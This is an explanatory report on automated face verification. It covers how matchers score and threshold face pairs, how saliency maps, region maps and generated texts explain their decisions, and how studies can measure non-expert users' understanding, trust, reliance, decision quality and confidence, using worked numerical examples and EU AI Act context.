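# Testing whether explanations of automated face matching help non-expert users

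## How automated face matching works and who is asked to understand it

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two face images show the same person. Border officers do it by eye when they compare a traveller with a passport photo, and shop assistants do it when they check an identity card before selling alcohol. Computers now do much of this work at airport gates, in banking apps and on phones. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, unlike face identification, in which a system searches a whole database for the person in one image. In this report, a "matcher" is an automated system that performs face verification.

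A face matcher's basic output is a decision about whether two images show the same person. In recent years, researchers have built tools that also explain the decision, for example with a coloured overlay on the face or a few sentences of text. Many of the people who would read these explanations have no training in computer vision, and whether the explanations help them has to be tested. Knowing what the matcher does makes it easier to see how to test this and how a study could get the wrong answer.

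### From two photographs to a verdict

The matcher first finds the face in each image and crops the picture to it. A neural network then turns each cropped face into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that in effect describes the characteristics of the face (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*). The network learns this conversion from large collections of labelled photographs. Training moves the vectors of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart.

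Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) explain in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that modern networks blend every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one compact vector. None of the numbers in this vector stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. The vector separates people very well, but even specialists can't be sure which attribute contributed to a given match.

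Next the matcher compares the two vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. The first photograph gives (1, 2, 2) and the second gives (2, −1, 2). The products are 2, −2 and 4, which add up to 4. Each vector has length 3, so the similarity score is 4/(3 × 3) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

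A score is not yet a decision. For that, someone has to choose a threshold, and the matcher accepts every pair that scores above it. Suppose a concert venue sets its threshold at 0.40 and a bank sets its own at 0.50. With the same two photographs and the same score of 0.44, the venue lets the person in and the bank turns the person away. Which of them has made a mistake depends on who is in the photographs:

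| The photographs show | Venue (threshold 0.40) accepts | Bank (threshold 0.50) rejects |
|---|---|---|
| one person (a match pair) | correct | false non-match |
| two people (a mismatch pair) | false match | correct |

A false match is a mismatch pair that the matcher accepts, and a false non-match is a match pair that it rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. According to Carragher and colleagues, operators set the threshold to give a level of false matches that they find acceptable. No setting eliminates both errors, because the scores of the two kinds of pair overlap. Poor lighting, a turned head, glasses or ten years of ageing can lower the score of a match pair, while twins, relatives and unrelated lookalikes can raise the score of a mismatch pair.

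An explanation that marks areas of a face can at best account for the score, not for the threshold. The bank's customer, who scored 0.44, failed as much because the bank set its threshold at 0.50 as because of anything in her face, and marking areas of her face cannot show her that. The threshold can also determine which explanation she gets. Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues, in *XAIface*, a European project on explainable face recognition, describe a method that displays a map of similar areas after an acceptance and a map of dissimilar areas after a rejection. Applied to the invented pair, it would show the venue's guest what the two faces share and the bank's customer how they differ, even though the photographs, vectors and score would be identical.

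### Who has to make sense of the result

Explanations are most directly useful to the officer or clerk who must accept or overrule the matcher. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* notes that automated systems at airports and borders run under human operators who can intervene and override them. These operators are professionals, but they are lay users here because they know about documents and faces and have not been taught about neural networks. They only need to know whether the matcher is wrong about the pair of faces on the screen.

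Someone whom the matcher has wrongly refused needs a reason she can act on, whether by taking off her glasses and trying again, supplying a newer photograph, or contesting the refusal. Learning that the system is nearly always right does not help her.

A citizen or juror usually doesn't have to process a stream of pairs. A citizen may have to judge whether a public body should use the system at all, and a juror may have to judge how much one match should count against a defendant. Courts already hear face comparisons from human specialists, whose evaluations are used as investigative leads and expert testimony (*Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* describes how they work). The error rate under comparable conditions is probably more useful to a juror than an explanation of one decision. An explanation might therefore work well for the clerk but badly for the juror, so a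 good result with one group can't be assumed to hold for the others without further testing.

An officer who compares the two faces without an explanation can make mistakes, because people are very good at matching faces they know but much worse with strangers. In the tests that Carragher and colleagues review, the average observer errs on 10 to 30% of pairs of strangers' faces, depending on the test.

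Working as a passport officer does not reliably make people better at matching faces either. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff of the Sydney Passport Office at their own desks. Thirty officers compared students, in person, with laptop photographs of either the same student or a similar-looking one. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. This was an easy version of the task, since the photographs were only days old and the impostors came from a small and varied group. A harder test paired new photographs with either photographs taken two years earlier or valid official ID photographs of unknown age. Officers and untrained students together recognised only 70.9% of the matching pairs. The officers took much longer than the students and did slightly better in only one of four conditions.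 On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs, the officers averaged 79.2%, not reliably different from the population norm of 81.3%. Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests.

Results are similar for *one-to-many* checks, where the operator looks through a list of candidates that the software returns. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that passport officers who did these checks daily were no better than students, who got more than half of the lists wrong.

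Individual scores vary widely around these averages. Some of the Sydney officers scored 100% and others below 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Forensic examiners are a separate group who compare faces slowly and by a set procedure. On a difficult matching test in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, they scored 90%, compared with 82% for students and 97% for seven "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural ability. Some people are therefore skilled at matching faces, but an employer cannot infer that skill from a job title or years of experience.

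Many leading matchers exceed 99.9% accuracy on standard collections of high-quality images, though they do worse on poor ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pairs, a matcher that errs on 0.1% makes 10 mistakes, while an officer judging the same pairs on her own might err on 20%. If their errors are independent (a simplification, since a blurred photograph makes the task harder for both), she disagrees with the matcher on about 2,006 pairs and is right on 8 of those. If she overrules the matcher whenever she disagrees, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 80%. If she never overrules it, her review changes nothing. She needs an explanation that helps her pick out those 8 pairs from the 2,006, which is a lot to expect of a coloured picture.

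### What the user may be given

At the venue that accepts the invented pair, the least the doorman can get is the matcher's decision, the word "match". He can't tell from this whether the pair passed easily or barely.

A similarity score, shown as 0.44 or perhaps "44%", gives him more information, but he could easily misread it as a 44% chance that the photographs show one person. The score measures the angle between two vectors. He cannot tell whether 0.44 is high or low without knowing the threshold and roughly how match and mismatch pairs usually score. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* examines such displays as used in Italy's automatic image recognition system.

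A saliency map is a colour overlay that marks the image areas said to have influenced the score. A program typically makes one by covering parts of a photograph and recording how the score changes. The doorman might see warm colours over the eyes and the bridge of the nose, fading towards the ears. He has to work out what they mean, since a highlighted eye could mean that the eyes in the two photographs match, or only that the matcher's score is sensitive to that area.

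Region maps are meant to ease that burden by colouring whole facial parts, such as the nose or the left eye. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues use green for parts that support the decision and magenta for parts that do not, and a stronger colour means a larger contribution. *Found in Translation* (2025) uses orange for similar areas and purple for dissimilar ones. Its examples include faces with the eyebrows removed, with a mask, and with another person's eyes and forehead pasted in, so readers can see whether the altered part is purple.

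A generated text explanation gives the reason in words. A language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), might write, "The shape of the jaw and the distance between the eyes agree; the difference in hairstyle is not significant." That example is invented, but VerLM is a real system that explains face verification in natural language, and *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. Text is the easiest of these formats for a lay reader to follow, and also the easiest to believe, because it sounds as if a person had looked carefully at the faces.

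### Why people ask for explanations

Developers want explanations to help them find faults in their own systems, and lay people don't need to understand those explanations. The usual argument for giving explanations to everyone else is that they build trust. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues hope their work will make face recognition more trusted and socially accepted. That is a reasonable aim for a technology that deserves more trust than it gets, but raising trust is different from improving decisions. An explanation that raises an officer's trust in all of the system's results equally also raises her trust in the wrong ones.

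A second argument comes from Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly with the help of available interpretation tools, and disregard or reverse that output where necessary. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. These requirements come close to specifying what an explanation should achieve for the officer at the desk.

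The oversight duty does not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The updated timeline in *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) shows that the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, apply from 2 December 2027. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the same date for the oversight duty.

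Most plain face verification falls outside the Act's duty, though papers on explainable face verification often cite the Act as a reason for their work. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists remote biometric identification but expressly excludes one-to-one verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. In the European Commission's *Biometrics* examples, unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account are out of scope, while identifying a burglary suspect from a security camera is in scope.

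The rules are less clear-cut for border checks. Annex III classes systems that recognise or identify people at the border as high-risk, except for the verification of travel documents. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* examples treat live face recognition against connected databases as covered. Their examples of excepted document checks concern chips, inks, signatures and morphed photographs, but do not include a gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport picture. The exclusion of one-to-one verification suggests that such a gate is not covered either, but that exclusion appears in the biometrics entry, not the border entry. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

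For remote identification, the Act goes further and requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for police and border authorities. Competence is the hardest of these to ensure, because training and experience did not predict accuracy in the Sydney results.

The refused person has a separate legal route through the General Data Protection Regulation. If a decision falls under its rules on automated decision-making, the organisation responsible must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers have argued for years over whether this gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. An Advocate General, an adviser to the European Court of Justice, has concluded that it does and that the information must be useful for challenging the decision,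 though the court's judgment in that case did not explicitly address the point. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues suggest that saliency maps may meet this standard because they show the relevant factors and their weights in colour, and because people can interpret them. That last claim still needs testing, and it is not obvious that a person could use a patch of magenta on a cheek to contest a refusal.

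### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the matcher used, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. An explanation can be one without being the other.

Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts photographs of two different people as a match, mainly because both are harshly lit from the left. A faithful map would highlight the shadowed cheek and a strip of background. An officer might take this for a malfunction, although it should make her doubt the match. A map that highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth would look sensible to almost anyone, but it would be false and would hide the real reason for the match.

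An explanation can be unfaithful even if nobody intends to deceive. Several methods fit a simpler model to the matcher's behaviour around one input, without examining its internal workings, and then explain the simpler model. Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues (2023) warn in *Explainability Protocol and Methods* that a poor approximation might produce misleading explanations. A language model that writes about two faces may go wrong even more easily, because it can describe the photographs fluently without access to the matcher's score.

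Region maps and texts carry a further risk because of how people learn to compare faces. The training module at the Sydney office told staff to "break the face into parts and compare each segment", and forensic guidelines prescribe a feature-by-feature comparison. An explanation that goes through the nose, the jaw and the eyes therefore resembles a careful human examination, although the matcher only compared two blended vectors. An officer who has learned to compare noses will find a remark about noses convincing whether or not the nose affected the score, and she cannot tell from the screen whether it did.

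## Deciding what counts as help and how to measure it

Suppose the passport officer's employer adds a region map to her screen. She may like the new screen better, learn which photographs tend to mislead the matcher, trust the matcher more, or make fewer mistakes. Each of these could be called "help", and studies often fail to distinguish them, but one can happen without the others. For example, she can like the map without learning anything from it, or trust the matcher more while letting more impostors through.

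The most important outcome is different for the officer, the refused customer and the juror. Liking, understanding, trust and decision quality each need a separate measure, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Liking and perceived clarity

Researchers usually use a rating scale, on which participants mark how much they agree with a series of statements. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used eight such statements to measure "explanation satisfaction", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "the saliency maps are useful to evaluate the classifier".

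Ratings like these are worth collecting. Officers will not look for long at a map they find confusing, and a designer can learn from low clarity scores that users don't understand the colours. A refused customer may also value a reason she can follow, whether or not it improves her chances of being accepted.

But people are poor judges of how much they have understood. Kares and colleagues tested 166 technology graduates, who are not quite lay users, on a related task using saliency maps for an image classifier, a program that names the object in a photograph. After some instruction and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. The graduates then predicted which new photographs the classifier would name correctly. Even the group with the most useful type of map got 37% of these predictions wrong, compared with about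 half for random guessing. Satisfaction ratings did not differ reliably between the three types of map, although the quality of the predictions did.

### Understanding

Someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do. Forward simulation tests this understanding by showing the user an input and asking them to predict the system's output.

Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, ran such a test with 280 lay people. The model named the emotion on a single face, a task related to face verification but different from it. In a training phase, participants saw one image that the model had labelled correctly and one it had labelled wrongly for each of seven emotions. All groups but one also saw explanations. Participants then saw 28 new images without the model's answer, but with explanations if their group received them.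 For each image, they chose answers to "What emotion is shown here?" and "What emotion will the model predict?" The study measured understanding by the share of correct answers to the second question.

The choice of images matters in a test like this because a user can predict a good system's decisions without knowing anything about it. An officer who judges 80% of face pairs correctly can predict about 80% of the decisions of a matcher that is 99.9% accurate, just by assuming that it will see what she sees. Nahulanthran and colleagues guarded against this by choosing images so that the model was wrong on half of them. If face pairs were chosen in the same way, the officer's assumption would let her predict only 50% of the decisions, provided she is equally accurate on the pairs the matcher gets right and those it gets wrong, and she would have to know something about the matcher to do better.

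An explanation can also give the answer away. The *XAIface* method described earlier uses one type of map for acceptances and another for rejections, so a participant could "predict" the decision from the type of map. A sentence about how well the jaws agree would be an even stronger hint. In a stricter test, participants see explanations during training but not when they make predictions. Another option is to ask about a change, such as whether the matcher would still refuse this customer if she took off her glasses, which is close to what she needs to know herself.

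In a related method, error detection, users say where the system goes wrong. Kares and colleagues asked participants to estimate what percentage of a class of images the classifier would get right, and scored each estimate by its distance from the true figure. With the most useful type of map, the estimates were off by about 18 percentage points on average.

In face verification, error detection tests an officer's understanding of the matcher only if the matcher's decision is hidden or the question covers a whole group of pairs ("Of 100 pairs with sunglasses, how many will the matcher get wrong?"). If she can see the decision "match", saying that the matcher is wrong is the same as saying that the photographs show two people, so the test measures her own decisions instead.

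Users who can predict when the matcher will make mistakes may still make bad decisions. For example, an officer may know that harsh light makes the matcher less reliable and still let a badly lit impostor through at the end of a long shift.

### Trust and reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people who make decisions with AI advice. Researchers measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording when people follow or overrule the system.

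Many studies treat a higher trust score as a success, but higher trust is an improvement only where the system's performance warrants it. One statement that Kares and colleagues used was that the participant would trust the classifier "completely", and it is hard to see why anyone should agree with that if the classifier makes mistakes. An error rate of one in a thousand on clear passport photographs would justify a lot of trust in a matcher at a passport desk, but the same matcher may warrant very little trust on dark footage from a shop camera. A map that raises trust equally in both settings is therefore useful for the passport photographs but harmful for the shop footage.

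Even at the desk, an officer should trust the matcher's correct decisions more than its wrong ones, but a single trust rating at the end of the session cannot show whether she did.

Trust questionnaires also predict behaviour inconsistently. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave 56 Londoners a face-matching test with decisions from a real matcher, and combined ten answers about trust in AI into one score. This score was practically uncorrelated (−0.04) with the share of the possible improvement that each person achieved with the matcher's help. A sample of 56 could have missed a weak relationship, though probably not a moderate one.

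*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43, on a different task, between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. These ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap between the two results, since Mueller and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI use, while the questions in the other study were about the specific system participants were using.

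It is safer to measure reliance directly, with two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong decisions that the user followed / all wrong decisions shown

under-reliance rate = correct decisions that the user overruled / all correct decisions shown

In a hypothetical example, the matcher is wrong on 10 of 100 pairs. An officer follows it on 6 of those 10, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and overrules it on 9 of the other 90, an under-reliance rate of 10%. A study needs both figures, because an officer who overruled everything would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

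Studies differ in the totals they divide by. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list divide by the number of cases in which the user's first answer differed from the advice, and they count over-reliance only when the user gave up a correct answer. Suppose the officer in the example had answered each pair once before seeing the matcher's decision, and had disagreed with it on 20 pairs. She was right on 6 of these and the matcher was right on 14. After seeing its decisions, she gave up a correct answer twice and kept a wrong one 9 times. By these formulas her over-reliance is 2/20, or 10%, and her under-reliance is 9/20, or 45%. She now seems to follow the matcher too little, whereas by the earlier rates she seemed to follow it too much. Percentages from two studies therefore shouldn't be compared without checking what each is a percentage of.

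Recording a user's answer before she sees the matcher's helps separate reliance from coincidence. An officer who would have said "match" anyway has not relied on the matcher when she agrees with it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected answers both before and after the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used such answers to calculate a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. The invented officer switched on 7 of 20 pairs, or 35%, but this figure doesn't show whether she was right to switch.

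Two further measures deal with that by separating the disagreements according to who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes them as follows:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the user changes her answer. The officer did so in 5 of 14 cases, or 36%.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which she keeps her answer. She did so in 4 of 6 cases, or 67%.

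Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the matcher's decision makes the test less realistic. Officers who see the decision immediately never commit to their own answer first, and people who have committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

### Decision quality

The simplest measure of decision quality is accuracy, the share of pairs that the user judges correctly. But accuracy combines how well the user tells match pairs from mismatch pairs with how readily she says "match", and an explanation might affect these separately.

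Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates them. A "match" answer to a match pair is a hit, and a "match" answer to a mismatch pair is a false alarm. Two formulas combine the rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart and rises as their ability improves. Response bias, c, is negative for someone who leans towards "match", positive for someone who leans towards "mismatch" and 0 if they lean neither way.

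A hit rate of 100% has no finite z value, so researchers adjust it slightly. Mueller and colleagues replaced a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of pairs of that kind. They also note that some researchers define a hit as a correctly spotted mismatch, which reverses the sign of c.

Here is an invented experiment in which users first work with the matcher's decision alone and then with the decision and a saliency map:

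| | Decision only | Decision and map |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.22 | −0.56 |
| Accuracy if half the pairs are mismatches | 85% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy if a tenth of the pairs are mismatches | 89% | 92.5% |

For the decision alone, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c is −½(1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. With the map, d′ hardly changes but c is much lower, which means users are only slightly better at telling people apart and say "match" more often for both same-person and different-person pairs.

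With these hit and false-alarm rates, the map raises accuracy only when fewer than a third of the pairs are mismatches. A laboratory that makes a tenth of the pairs mismatches would see accuracy rise by 3.5 points and might recommend the map, while one that uses equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs would see accuracy fall by 2.5 points and conclude that the map does harm.

For 1,000 travellers, of whom 100 are impostors, the apparent success means that officers with the map wrongly refuse 45 honest travellers instead of 90, but admit 30 impostors instead of 20. The total number of mistakes drops from 110 to 75, but if admitting one impostor is worse than refusing five honest travellers, the map has made things worse. Accuracy can't show this because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Someone who said "match" to all 1,000 travellers would be 90% accurate, compared with 89% for the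 officers without the map.

An experiment with cars instead of faces produced a very similar result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with a written explanation for every verdict. Participants' accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the full display.

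Participants with the full display accepted correct advice more often than those with the bare verdict (77.4%, up from 67.8%), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6%, up from 56.2%), although the change on wrong advice could have been chance. The same two formulas apply if we count accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. With these pooled rates, d′ is roughly 0.31 for the bare verdict and 0.38 for the full display, while c goes from −0.31 to −0.56. Accuracy rose mostly because participants agreed more often with a system that was usually right. If the system had been right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would have produced accuracies of 55.8% with the bare verdict and 56.4% with the full display.

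Agreeing more often with a good adviser is still a benefit, but agreeing too rarely calls for a different remedy from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. They split the shortfall into a part that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely and a part that comes from failing to tell cases apart. If officers follow an excellent matcher too rarely, telling them its error rate might help as much as showing them an explanation map. If they cannot tell its good decisions from its bad ones, they need information about the individual pair of faces.

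### Comparing the team with the matcher alone

The people in the used-car experiment would have scored 75% if they had accepted every piece of advice, but the best group scored only 66.9%. A study that only compared people with and without explanations would not have revealed this.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that shows how such a shortfall arises. It assumes that people and machines make independent errors, and that people keep their answer when the machine agrees with them:

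team accuracy = pm + p(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − p)mh

Here p is the person's accuracy on her own and m is the matcher's. When the two disagree, h is the share of the matcher's correct decisions that she accepts, and f is the share of its wrong decisions that she accepts. The terms cover the pairs that both get right, the pairs that only she gets right and on which she keeps her answer, and the pairs that only the matcher gets right and on which she accepts its decision.

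Across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, Berger and colleagues found that people accepted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases. They stood firm against wrong advice in 80%. With these values (h = 0.34, f = 0.20), the officer who is right on 80% of pairs and the matcher that is right on 99.9% reach a team accuracy of 86.8%. The AI systems in those datasets were right only 77% of the time on average, so people might well defer more to a matcher as good as this one. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how the same result can look like a success or a failure:

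| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80% |
| Officer with the matcher | 86.8% |
| Matcher alone | 99.9% |

The team does clearly better than the officer alone, but it makes over a hundred times as many mistakes as the matcher alone. In the earlier set of 10,000 pairs, the officer could correct the matcher on only 8. Even if she corrected all 8, the team would do better than the matcher only if she wrongly overruled it on no more than 7 other pairs.

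Face-matching results are consistent with this. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, the matcher was right on all 160 pairs, and participants knew it had scored over 99.9% on similar tests. They were more accurate with its help, but none reached 100%.

The comparison with the unaided person still matters. Where a law or an employer requires a person to decide, she cannot be removed, so it is useful to know whether the matcher improves her decisions. A matcher can also make her decisions worse if it is poor enough and she follows it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. To do that, a study needs a group that sees the matcher's decision without any explanation, since the decision alone may account for the whole improvement.

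### Confidence

When an officer answers "match" or "mismatch", her confidence in that answer determines whether she asks for a second document or calls a colleague. She is well calibrated if she is right about 70% of the time when she is 70% confident, and about 90% of the time when she is 90% confident.

The Brier score, first devised for weather forecasts, is a common measure of stated confidence:

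Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who states 50% every time scores 0.25, whatever her accuracy.

Suppose three clerks each judge ten pairs (another invented example):

| | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |
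| Ben | 70% | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Cleo | 90% | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate, but Ana's score is worse because she is overconfident. Ben and Cleo are both perfectly calibrated on average, but Cleo scores much better because she makes fewer mistakes. The Brier score therefore reflects both accuracy and calibration, so a study should also report the difference between average confidence and accuracy. That difference is 20 percentage points for Ana and zero for Ben and Cleo.

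A quicker method is to ask participants once, at the end, how many answers they think they got right. He and colleagues subtract the true number from this estimate. The difference shows whether people overrate themselves in general, but not whether they were sure of their right answers and unsure of their wrong ones, because someone can estimate her total exactly and still have been most confident about her mistakes.

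The answer scale limits what researchers can calculate. Mueller and colleagues had participants choose between "guess", "think" and "definitely" for each answer. This scale is easy for lay people to use and good enough to show confidence rising or falling, but researchers can calculate a Brier score from it only if they assign a probability to each word.

The Brier formula can also score a user's confidence in the matcher, if the user states how likely the matcher's decision is to be right and the outcome is whether it was right. An explanation that gave the officer useful information about individual pairs would lower her confidence in the wrong decisions without lowering it in the correct ones.

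## Checking that a map or text is true to the system

Suppose a research team adds a region map to the officers' screens and finds that they overrule the matcher less often. The team has learned how officers respond to information about what the matcher used only if the map is accurate; otherwise, it has learned only that a coloured face can persuade them. The officers' answers could be identical either way, so the team cannot tell from the user study alone which effect it measured.

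The team has to check that the map reflects how the matcher works before testing whether it helps users. This check needs no participants, because a researcher can run the matcher repeatedly on altered photographs and see how the score changes. An unfaithful map could still help by luck, for instance by making an officer look longer at the eyes, but a printed note telling her to do so might have the same effect.

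### Why a map has to show differences as well as similarities

Saliency maps come from research on image classifiers, where they mark the parts of one photograph that led to a label such as "cat". Face verification compares two photographs, and an area can matter because the faces agree there or because they differ. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi argue in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) that an explanation should show the similar areas when the matcher accepts a pair and the dissimilar areas when it rejects one. Most earlier methods marked only similar areas, so they would not show the customer whom the bank refused what had counted against her.

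There is also a case for showing both similar and different areas after either decision, since a doorman trying to catch a false match needs to see the differences at least as much as the similarities.

On these maps, "similar" means only that the score tends to fall when something covers the area. Two noses can look alike to an officer and still have almost no effect on the score.

### Hiding random patches

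CorrRISE, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, needs no access to the inside of the matcher. It only feeds in images and reads off scores:

1. Take two face photographs, A and B, each 112 pixels wide and high. Cover parts of A with ten square patches, each 30 pixels wide, in random positions.
2. Have the matcher compare the covered A with the untouched B, and record the similarity score.
3. Repeat this with new random positions, 500 times in all.
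4. For each pixel of A, calculate the correlation between how visible the pixel was and how high the score was.
5. Mark pixels with a positive correlation as similar and pixels with a negative correlation as dissimilar.
6. Do the same for B, leaving A untouched.

For example, the score might average 0.33 when a pixel on the left eyebrow is visible and 0.27 when a patch hides it. The pixel's visibility and the score are positively correlated, so that pixel counts as similar. The method puts patches on only one photograph at a time because a matcher may accept two unrelated faces that have the same patches on them.

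These settings come from the 2023 version, which darkened patches of the image by random amounts. In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) black the patches out completely, which worked best of the options they tried.

The procedure limits what a reader can learn from the map. Each patch is more than a quarter as wide as the picture, so the map blurs fine detail. Ten patches hide roughly half the face, and the matcher is therefore scoring pictures unlike any it will process at a passport desk. With 500 runs, random variation often produces correlations of up to about 0.09 in either direction, so a faint colour may be due to chance. A correlation shows how consistently the score changes when an area is hidden, but not by how much. The refused customer cannot learn from it whether taking off her glasses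 would add 0.01 or 0.10 to her score.

### Removing one facial part at a time

The region maps in *Found in Translation* come from a more direct procedure. A program places landmark points on the face, and the researchers use these to divide it into named parts. They tried two divisions into 13 parts and one into 30. The method then hides one part in both photographs, has the matcher compare them again, and calculates:

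change for a part = original score − score with that part hidden

If the score falls without the part, the change is positive and the part counts as similar. If the score rises, the change is negative and the part counts as dissimilar.

Two adjustments follow. The method multiplies each change by a weight for how important that part is to the matcher in general, judged over many photographs. With three parts, the most important gets a weight of 3, the next 2 and the last 1. It then divides each positive result by the total of the positive results, and each negative result by the total size of the negative ones. Here is an invented example for the pair that scored 0.44, leaving out one further weighting factor in the published algorithm:

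| Part hidden | New score | Change | Weight | Weighted change | Share on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 79% of the orange (similar) |
| Nose | 0.40 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 | 21% of the orange (similar) |
| Mouth | 0.49 | −0.05 | 1 | −0.05 | 100% of the purple (dissimilar) |

Without the eyes, the pair's score would fall below the venue's threshold of 0.40. The score would still be below the bank's threshold of 0.50 without the mouth, so the mouth alone did not cause the bank to reject the customer.

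The map does not show all of this. The mouth gets the deepest purple because it is the only dissimilar part, although hiding it moved the score only half as much as hiding the eyes did. The weights also combine results for this pair with how much the matcher relies on each part in general. With 30 parts, a given change in score counts thirty times as much for the top-ranked part as for the bottom-ranked one. If a matcher rarely relies on the chin but did so for this pair, the chin may look unimportant.

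Hiding one part at a time can also miss parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose the matcher needs only one eye, and either will do. Hiding either eye alone changes little, so the map makes both look unimportant. Hiding both eyes together, as a single part, would make them look important to the same decision.

### Testing a map without users

A map can look sensible simply because the method always highlights the middle of the face. To rule this out, Lu and colleagues replaced everything a face network had learned with random numbers and ran CorrRISE on it again. The maps turned into nonsense, as they should, because the network could no longer recognise anyone. If they had still neatly highlighted eyes and noses, CorrRISE would have failed the test. The result shows that the maps depend on the network, but they could still mark the wrong areas.

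A more demanding test hides areas in order of their claimed importance. If the order is right, hiding the first few areas should affect the matcher most. *Found in Translation* tested rankings of facial parts this way on two face networks, measuring the change in the face vectors for 750 images and the change in the score for 350 pairs. It compared three ranking techniques with a random order, and all three beat the random order at some point. LIME did best throughout, while MAGE started poorly and improved only after several parts were hidden.

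Beating a random order "at some point" is an easy standard to meet. A forehead covers more of the picture than an eyebrow, so a ranking by size alone might pass. The test also checked only the general ranking of parts, which feeds into the weights, not the finished map that a user would see for a particular pair.

Lu and colleagues (2024) test finished maps across a whole collection of images. They hide a growing share of the pixels that the maps rank highest and track how fast the matcher's accuracy falls. They also add the same pixels to blank images and track how fast accuracy rises. CorrRISE did better than rival methods, particularly on maps of similar areas. The evidence is weaker for maps of dissimilar areas, which the refused customer needs.

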